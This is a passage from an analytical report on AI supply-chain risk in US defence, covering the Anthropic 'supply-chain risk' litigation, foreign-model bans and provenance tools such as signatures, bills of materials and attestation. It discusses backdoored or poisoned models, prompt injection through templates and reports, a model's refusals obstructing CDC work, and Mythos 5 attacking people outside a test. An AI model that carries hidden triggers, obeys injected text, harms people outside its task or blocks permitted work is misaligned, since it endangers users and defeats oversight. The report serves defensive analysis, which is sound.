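Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The agreements of 1 May were meant to prevent such reliance. He described them as a way to secure "diversity of supply", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), although some of the companies were still finalising their contracts at the time.

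The eight companies supply different things, so they cannot all replace one another. In a commentary for Federal News Network, the technology researcher Roslyn Layton sorts them by what the department expects from each. OpenAI and Google supply frontier models, Nvidia supplies computing hardware, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services supply large-scale deployment, and Reflection supplies open-weight models. She lists SpaceX for communications, but SpaceX now also owns xAI, which makes Grok. Reflection had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote in July. An office that lost its main model that month would have had perhaps three established developers on the list to choose from, and would still have needed someone to host the replacement.

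Suppose that an agency can use models from three suppliers, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable during a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.05³ = 0.000125

or 0.0125 per cent. Now suppose that all three also depend on one shared component, such as a cloud host, which has a 2 per cent chance of failing. The agency loses everything if that component fails, or if it works but each supplier fails for its own reasons:

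0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0201

The result is about 2 per cent, or 160 times the earlier figure. A single supplier relying on the same host would be unavailable about 6.9 per cent of the time, so the extra suppliers still reduce the risk considerably. Adding a fourth supplier would make almost no difference, but a host twice as reliable would halve the risk.

These numbers are invented, but shared components are common. The Army workspace that offers models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral reaches all of them through Ask Sage's platform, and several models can run inside Maven, which Palantir controls. Suppliers that share no components can also fail together, for example if a new law affects all of them or their employees object to the same kind of operation.

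More suppliers can make a compromise more likely. If 5 per cent is instead the chance that an attacker has compromised a particular supplier, the chance that at least one of the three is compromised is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

or about 14 per cent. That may be an acceptable price if the agency keeps two of the models in reserve, disconnected from its data. It is a worse bargain if all three read the same reports every night and any one of them could leak or distort them.

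A reserve supplier is useful only if the agency can switch to it quickly. If approval takes a year, an unapproved second model is little help in a month-long crisis. The staff would need to keep the reserve model approved, run the summary agent on it from time to time and fix whatever breaks. This roughly doubles some of the work, and Layton accepts that a system with many suppliers is harder to integrate. The June memorandum tells agencies to change their procurement processes so they can quickly bring in models from several vendors, which should help with approval but not with rebuilding the agents.

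### Foreign suppliers and foreign governments

A supplier's nationality is a separate issue from its power over its customers. If an agency ran DeepSeek-R1 on an isolated network, DeepSeek could not read the agency's requests, change the model or switch it off. An American company providing a hosted service would have far more power over the agency. The main objection to the Chinese model is that its developer, or a government able to pressure that developer, may have tampered with the weights before publishing them.

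US law bars some AI from defence systems because of who made it. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (AGORA) told the Secretary of Defense to require the removal of certain AI from the department's systems within 30 days of the act becoming law. The ban covers AI from DeepSeek, the Chinese company High Flyer, and any business that High Flyer owns, funds or supports or in which it has a stake of at least 20 per cent. Contractors also may not use this AI in work for the department. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

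The section is much weaker for most other Chinese developers. The secretary only had to "consider" guidance excluding AI from companies that he judged a risk to national security and that are based in a covered nation, under its influence, or on certain US government lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) names the covered nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its summary goes further than the text by describing a ban on AI from all four. Under the text itself, a model from Moonshot would be forbidden only if the secretary had issued such guidance. Section 6604 separately requires the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

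A ban based on a model's origin is easy to apply because it requires no testing, but modern models have mixed origins. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, began as a Moonshot model. Section 1532 covers DeepSeek's models and their successors but does not specify whether this includes a model that an American company makes by further training DeepSeek's weights. A developer's nationality also does not establish how its model behaves, which has to be tested.

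China's armed forces seem to prefer domestic suppliers too. Layton lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu AI among the companies whose products are entering China's military systems. Using domestic suppliers protects the armed forces from decisions made in Washington, but they still depend on those companies.

Allies of the United States may depend on both an American company and the American government. Some allies share intelligence with Washington through Maven, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's reporting. The June memorandum protects the US government from changes it has not approved, but offers allies no equivalent protection. If Washington approved a change to a shared system, the change would meet the memorandum's approval requirement even if an ally objected.

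The removal of Claude illustrates the risk. Allies had no part in the dispute over contract terms. If an ally had built workflows on Claude inside Maven, and Palantir had also removed Claude from the ally's version, the ally would have had to rebuild them on an American timetable. An ally could reduce this risk by buying directly from a developer, holding its own copy of a model's weights or paying for a domestic platform. But part of Maven's value to an ally is its connection to American intelligence, which a domestic platform would not provide by itself.

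### The case for open-weight models run by the government

If suppliers and their governments can both interrupt a service, an agency might prefer to run an open-weight model itself. Michael called open source "a new effort" for the department, and the June memorandum lets agencies adapt open-source technology and, where commercial products are unsuitable, develop their own. The argument for making such models the normal choice has five premises:

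1. The agency must be able to keep its agent running whatever the supplier decides.
2. If the agency runs its own copy of the weights, the supplier can no longer withdraw, change or monitor the model.
3. The agency can use the weights to find out how the model will behave.
4. An open-weight model is good enough for the work.
5. The government can provide the computers and staff to run it.

An agent that supports operations clearly needs continuity, but this is less clear for one that fills in travel forms, which staff could do without for a month.

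An agency's control over its copy of an openly published model is the strongest part of the argument, because it follows from how the model is delivered. But the copy will age, and the publisher may not release a successor. An agency can also get this control over a closed model if the supplier installs the weights on a government network under a contract that lets the agency keep them.

Layton relies on the claim that access to a model's weights reveals how it behaves. She calls open-weight models "inspectable" and argues that the government can test them for bias, make them follow rules of engagement and check that they comply with the law. But an engineer who opens the file sees billions of numbers, and no known method of reading them reliably shows how the model will respond to every report it might receive. Searching the file for the words "ignore the bridge" would find nothing, even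 if somebody had trained the model to do that.

In its study of DeepSeek-R1, CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so it could collect about 30,000 responses without the developer's permission or knowledge. It still could not explain the insecure code it found. Holding the weights lets engineers test more freely and privately, and repeat a test on exactly the same model, but they still have to do the testing.

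The quality of open-weight models is a more practical difficulty. In the Google DeepMind experiment on prompt injection, three Chinese models of this kind were much easier to hijack than Gemini 4 Argon. Section 1532 bans one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the department's systems anyway. An American alternative from Reflection would avoid the problem of Chinese origin, but it would still have to perform well in tests.

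It is uncertain whether the government can run such models at scale. The June memorandum ordered a plan to give all national security agencies adequate computing resources, which suggests that some lacked them. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own technical capacity and accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first. They particularly emphasize the data systems that feed the models. If an agency's data stays in Palantir's platform, a free model will do little to reduce its dependence on Palantir.

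The argument is therefore more convincing for a reserve model than for the main one. A reserve only has to produce an adequate morning summary until staff can replace the lost model. The agency can also limit the risk of hijacking by giving the reserve fewer tools and no internet access.

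## What the law counts as a supply-chain risk

A US agency that doesn't want to depend on a supplier can stop buying from it. Two procurement statutes let the government go further and exclude a company as a "supply-chain risk", which also keeps the company's products out of other contractors' work for the agency. The statutes define the term differently. In March 2026 the Department of Defense used both against Anthropic, and by the end of September the company had won under one and lost under the other. The label does not necessarily mean that anyone has found a fault in a product, so an official who sees it needs to know which statute it is based on.

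### The two definitions

Congress created the older power, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in the 2011 defence authorisation act because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. The newer power, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government had rarely used the newer power before, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

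The table draws on the two main rulings in the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, issued *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
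| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
| What the power protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
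| Who must hear of it | Committees of Congress | The supplier, with a chance to respond first unless the matter is urgent |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, in Anthropic's case | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under both statutes, the official may exclude a product that fits the definition only after finding in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

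### From Claude Gov to the designations

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work supplied through Anthropic's partner companies. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

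At first the department did not treat these two restrictions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the department had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. He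 offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

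Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

The formal justification came after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

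### What Anthropic could see or change after delivery

Michael claimed in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He cited no technical means of doing this, and Lin found none in the government's records.

Two Anthropic executives said in sworn statements that once Anthropic hands the model to the department or to a main contractor, it cannot open the model, change it, shut it down or read the staff's prompts. They said Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. They also said the company has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on a model it has delivered.

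A delivered model does not change by itself, so Anthropic can alter Claude's behaviour only by training a replacement. Before the department approves a replacement, its own testers and the companies that host the model give the new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

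Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. But the government did not contradict it, despite having access to the systems and strong reason to do so. The account also fits what one would expect when a supplier installs model weights on a network it cannot reach.

The government's case changed once Anthropic had explained this. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still wrote that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

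A supplier with a live connection could shut a model down during a battle, and the department could not prevent it. A poisoned update, by contrast, works only if the department tests the new version, misses the fault and installs it, so the department can protect itself for a while by keeping the old version. But staff might use a poisoned model for months without noticing, whereas they would notice a shutdown at once.

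### The two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under § 4713. On 26 March Lin suspended the § 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), but it agreed to hear the case quickly. The department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

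Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read § 3252 to cover covert acts and hacks, but not a supplier openly insisting on certain contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

The department had skipped several of the safeguards that § 3252 and its own rules require. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the government's records described no alternative that the department had considered. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment was made by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

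On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude within the meaning of the statute when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority said that the company had "noble intentions" but that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

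Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on a common rule that a general phrase at the end of a statutory list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce."

The wording gives each side some support. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, "sabotage" and "maliciously" add nothing to the definition, because every act of sabotage would already count as manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. But Congress had the older statute as a model in 2018 and wrote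 "any person" where that statute has "an adversary". It also added "extract data" to the list, and extracting data doesn't in itself imply a bad motive.

The two rulings are compatible on the definitions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because it agreed that "adversary" and "subvert" imply hostility, while the words of § 4713 do not. The courts disagree about why the government acted. The majority, in the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin emphasised that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement.

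The timing doesn't show whether the department was reacting to Amodei's public criticism or to his final refusal, because he made both in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence. It gave Anthropic's insistence on its terms as the first reason the risk had grown, but it also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That supports Lin's finding that speech was one of the motives. It is less clear that the department would have accepted the restrictions if Anthropic had kept quiet about them. Henderson did not decide the question, because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

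The § 4713 designation remains in force, and National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement. The designation bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, but not from the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse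 predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### The government's argument about trust

Without the claim about real-time shutdown, the government's case depends on whether the department can trust Anthropic. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, and the department cannot inspect the model well enough to check that behaviour. Anthropic has also shown that it may limit what the military does with Claude. The government therefore argues that relying on Claude is a risk.

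Nobody disputes that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour. The company blocks Claude from helping with tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a written constitution. Amodei has described the result as an "identity, character, values, and personality". The DC Circuit majority called Anthropic's manipulation of Claude a "certainty" rather than a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

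Lin replied that this does not set Anthropic apart, because many of the department's technology suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Henderson objected that Congress passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

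The claim that the department cannot inspect Claude has good technical grounds. Michael warned of a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Experiments by Hu and colleagues support the general worry, because a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have approved their poisoned agents.

Lin answered that the department tests every version of Claude on the kinds of work it plans to use it for. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a fault, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's products had found wrongdoing. This is a good legal answer, because an agency's records must support the reasons it gives. It is weaker as engineering, because the department's testers would not know the trigger either. But tests of the models that replaced Claude have the same weakness, so it can't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

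The government relied on the two restrictions and three incidents to show that Anthropic might limit military use. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In December 2025, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation overseas. RedState reports that press articles in the court file identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

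Lin thought each incident was weaker evidence than the government claimed. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The proposed phone call was an offer to relax a restriction. Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to how it had used Claude in the overseas operation. The restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised the product.

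The D.C. Circuit's majority considered the same kind of evidence from the viewpoint of a commander who needs the model to work, and concluded that the dispute over the operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". A commander could hardly stop to telephone a supplier during an attack, so the concern is reasonable even if Anthropic made the offer in good faith. The CDC incident also supports the concern in one respect, because it shows that a model's trained refusals can obstruct a government user when nobody intends them to.

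Calling reliance on Claude a "risk" can mean that Claude might refuse a lawful task because Anthropic has openly trained it to, or that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to sabotage an operation. The evidence supports the first danger much better than the second. The first is enough under § 4713, as the majority reads it. But the government had to show the second under § 3252, and Lin found no reasoning that connected a supplier's open insistence on its terms to a fear of sabotage.

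The government's own filings make it harder to accept the second danger as the reason for the exclusion. The government told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the department. If so, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the danger, and suppliers that did sign are just as dangerous unless the department has some other reason to trust them. A company planning secret sabotage would also have had good reason to sign and keep quiet, so a supplier's open refusal is, if anything, weak evidence against covert intentions. A bitter dispute might, however, change the supplier's attitude.

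Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The government could still have worried more narrowly that Claude would openly refuse certain tasks, since an agency could reasonably want Mythos for finding software flaws but not want Claude in a weapon.

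Outside the courts, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, defends the government on this narrower ground. He accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier staying in a critical system while reserving control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the department to stop using Claude, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it is harder to see why the department also needed a designation.

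The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred. However, the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a standard version of Claude, so the government's argument has some merit. The D.C. Circuit's majority also accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to a slow and uncertain review of Claude's role in each system.

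Henderson was more concerned about the next supplier to disagree with the department. She wrote that such a company would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The other developers on the department's classified networks have accepted its clause for now, but any of them might want to add a restriction after an accident or a change in the law.

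### Four test cases

The table shows how the definitions differ in practice by applying them to ordinary events. In each case, the staff rent the summary agent's model from an American company that runs it on its own servers. The table uses § 3252 as Lin read it and § 4713 as the majority and the dissent read it. No court has ruled on an unpaid bill or a routine update, so those entries are inferences from the judges' reasoning.

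| What the supplier might do | § 3252 | § 4713, majority | § 4713, dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the account because the agency has not paid | No | Probably | No |
| Install a routine update that changes how the model searches | No | Probably | No |
| Train the model to refuse targeting work, and announce it | No | Yes | No |
| Secretly train the model to skip reports about the bridge | Yes, if an adversary is behind it | Yes | Yes |

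National Law Review uses the example of an unpaid bill to argue that the majority's reading covers any online service that can cut off a customer. Closing an account controls the product's operation and denies the agency its use. The supplier could reply that it changed only who may log in and did not manipulate the product. That reply is plausible, but a court that read the broad words "operate, or control" literally might reject it.

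A routine update, even a security fix, fits the majority's definition more easily, because an update is meant to change how the product works. Nearly every software supplier can send updates, so on this reading the definition covers almost all of them. The effective limits are therefore the two written findings on necessity and less intrusive measures. For the summary agent, one obvious less intrusive measure would be to test each update before the staff use it. An agency that excluded the supplier without trying this would have a weak case, unless the judges deferred to it as readily as the majority deferred to Hegseth.

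The announced refusal is close to what happened to Anthropic, but the result may depend on how the supplier enforces it. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A platform company that resells another company's model may have no way to train it. If it only wrote the restriction into its contract, the agency could still breach the contract and use the product for targeting, and it is unclear what the company would have manipulated. The agency's lawyers might point to the company's power to close the account, which raises the same uncertainty as the case of the unpaid bill.

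Both statutes clearly cover a secret change made for a hostile state. The supplier itself does not have to be hostile, since § 3252 is about what an adversary may do to a system. The department could apparently use § 3252 against an honest company whose servers a foreign intelligence service might break into, as the SVR did at SolarWinds. Such a designation would be close to what Congress described in 2010.

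The statutes also differ on secret changes made without a hostile motive. If the supplier secretly made the model skim long reports to save computing costs, the analyst might miss the same sighting near the bridge. Section 3252 would probably not apply, because no adversary would be involved. Section 4713 probably would, even on Henderson's reading, because she would include deceptive manipulation.

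Neither definition fits a model that misbehaves without anyone having tampered with it. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise, though nobody had trained it to do so. Even if training counts as manipulation, both definitions describe a person who acts "so as to" disrupt or otherwise affect a system, and it would be hard to describe an accident of training that way. An agency worried about such a model would do better to rely on its ordinary freedom not to buy or install it.

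## Proving where a component came from

A supply-chain designation determines whether an agency may use a company's products, but it does not establish that the model weights on the agency's network are the ones the company made. Establishing that is a question of provenance, the record of a component's origin and history.

Suppose the staff receive a file of weights for the summary agent. Provenance can support three claims about the file: that nobody has altered it since its release, that a particular company released it, and that the company made it in a particular way, for example by training a certain earlier model on certain data. All three can be true of a dangerous model. If an employee of the company added training examples that teach the model to skip reports about the bridge, the file is still unaltered since its release and still comes from the company. The training record may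 also be accurate, if it lists those examples under an ordinary name.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, also lets a supplier attach claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. The customer can prove that the supplier made the claim, but still has to decide whether to believe it. If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is for the customer to trust that supplier less in future, which is too late for a commander who has already acted on the model's faulty summary.

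### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 256 binary digits whether the file contains one report or hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first.

A hash is poor protection if it travels with the file, because an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too. Digital signatures solve this problem. The developer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the private one. For the summary agent's model, the procedure would be:

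1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with its private key.
3. The staff get the developer's public key by a separate route and confirm whose it is.
4. They use the public key to check the signature on the manifest.
5. They compute the hashes of the files they received and compare them with the manifest.

Staff can do the last two steps on an isolated network. CoSAI recommends checking the files after download and again just before the software loads the model, because someone could alter them in storage. The procedure also works for software packages.

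A signature is strong evidence that files were not tampered with on a download site or on the disk that carries them to a classified network, but it is no evidence about what happened before the developer signed them. CoSAI advises developers to sign early because an insider could change a model between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, but it describes signing them just before publication, so the signature alone does not rule out a change between the end of training and signing.

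CoSAI warns that attackers can use a leaked key to sign malicious files, gives SolarWinds as an example, and describes short-lived signing certificates as an emerging standard. But a short-lived certificate would not have stopped SolarWinds from signing the malicious update, because the SVR's operators altered Orion before the company signed it.

### Files that the signature does not cover

Publishers often sign only some of the files in a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that they commonly leave out templates and configuration files. A template arranges the staff's instructions and the reports into the text that the model receives. An attacker could add a line to the template telling the model to ignore the bridge, and the signature on the weights would still be valid. Signing the whole release and checking all of it whenever the agent runs would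 prevent this.

Many users run a quantised copy of a model, often made by someone other than the developer. Quantising stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the developer's signature does not cover such a copy, and that whoever made it could add a backdoor and still give the copy a valid signature. An agency can avoid this risk by making its own copy from the signed original.

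### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a program. When somebody discovers a flaw in a package, an organisation can search its SBOMs to find out whether it uses that package. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from thirteen other countries, sets out what an SBOM should contain. The minimum elements now include a hash of each component and the signature of the SBOM's producer. The producer must also state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. But an SBOM may omit files that are not code, which could include model weights.

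The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) extended the idea to AI in May. Its list includes a hash of the model, the earlier model it came from, how its developers trained it, the origin and hash of each dataset, and connections to outside services such as web search. A buyer of Cursor's Composer 2 could learn from such a list that the model began as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The table applies these inventories to the summary agent. It also includes a tool on a partner's server, to show how such a tool differs from one the staff run themselves.

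| Part | What the inventory can record | What the staff can check | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer, version, hash and earlier model | The file matches the signed release | How the model behaves |
| Training data | Name, origin and hash of each dataset | Usually nothing, because the developer keeps the data | Missing entries and poisoned text |
| Database connector | Publisher, version and hash | The installed code matches the approved code | Faults in the approved code, and the rows the database returns |
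| Tool on a partner's server | Name, address and hash of its description | The description has not changed | The code on the server |
| Overnight reports | Nothing, because nobody has written them yet | The sender's signature, if there is one | False statements and hostile text |

Training data is the hardest part to check. Only 7.1 per cent of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, list their training datasets, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Fewer than 8 per cent of those models had received even one "like", so the figure may not hold for the well-known models an agency would consider. Even a complete list would not show that the data was free of poisoned text, because a matching hash shows only that a dataset is the same as the one originally hashed, which may already have been poisoned.

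To detect changes to a tool's settings after approval, engineers can record hashes of the approved settings in a lockfile and check the current settings against them before each use. Bhardwaj describes a program called MCPShield that does this for MCP servers. It detects altered settings but doesn't analyse what a tool does. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the server's owner can also change the tool's code without changing its description. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues want bills of materials to cover prompts and the tools that agents discover while working, but consider this an open problem. An inventory compiled before deployment can't list a tool the agent hasn't found yet. The agent's software could log such tools, though this would help investigators more than it would prevent an attack.

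Partner agencies can sign their reports, which makes forgeries easier to reject. But a genuine report may quote a captured document that contains a prompt injection, and its signature would still be valid.

An inventory of a hosted model may also lack the model's hash. Under the G7 guidance, anyone compiling an inventory without access to the model file marks the hash as unknown, and a platform company that rents its model from a developer would have to do this. CISA also says online services change so often that a new inventory for every change might overwhelm both supplier and customer.

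### Checking a machine that someone else runs

Hardware attestation lets an agency check which software a remote machine is running. The machine contains a chip with a private key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. As the machine starts, it records hashes of the software it loads. The agency sends a random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number. The agency checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. The random number shows that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one.

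If the summary agent used a hosted model, attestation could reveal that the supplier had replaced the weights overnight, as long as the recorded hashes included the weights. Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is an individual submission and not a standard. It would go further by having each answer signed along with details of the model that produced it, partly to catch suppliers that quietly substitute a weaker model.

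Attestation works only if the agency knows the correct hashes and trusts the chip's manufacturer. Even then, an attacker may exploit a flaw in approved software after the machine has started. Researchers have also defeated attestation hardware by physically tampering with it, which a supplier could do in its own data centre. Attestation is therefore better at detecting careless changes or a remote intruder than tampering by a determined supplier. It also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the agency approved it.

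### Thompson's argument about build tools

Reading a program's source code does not show that the finished program is safe. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was an attack through a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he made a second change, which made the compiler add both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Once he had compiled this version, he could delete both changes from the source code. The source code of the login program and the compiler would then be clean, but every compiler built with the altered one would still add the password. He concluded: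 "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

An agency could read every line of the source code for the summary agent's database connector and still install a connector that drops rows, if the compiler adds code that does this. In a simpler version of this attack, the SolarWinds attackers changed a source file only while the company's machines were building Orion.

AI models are now used to build software. When a model writes source code, reviewers can at least read it, though reading source code would not have exposed the backdoor in Thompson's compiler. The work of a model that generates or grades training data for another model is harder to review, because its influence ends up in the second model's billions of weights.

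### Rebuilding software and repeating training

A build is reproducible if different people can compile the same source code and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, passed tests of reproducibility. If Orion's build had been reproducible, and SolarWinds had also built it from the original source on separate, clean machines, the company would have found that the two builds produced different files.

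Reproducible builds do not defeat Thompson's attack if everyone uses descendants of the same altered compiler. David A. Wheeler's remedy is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile that source code again, and compare the final file with the suspect compiler. If the builds are otherwise reproducible, a difference points to tampering. The comparison cannot detect malicious code in the source itself, because every rebuild will include it.

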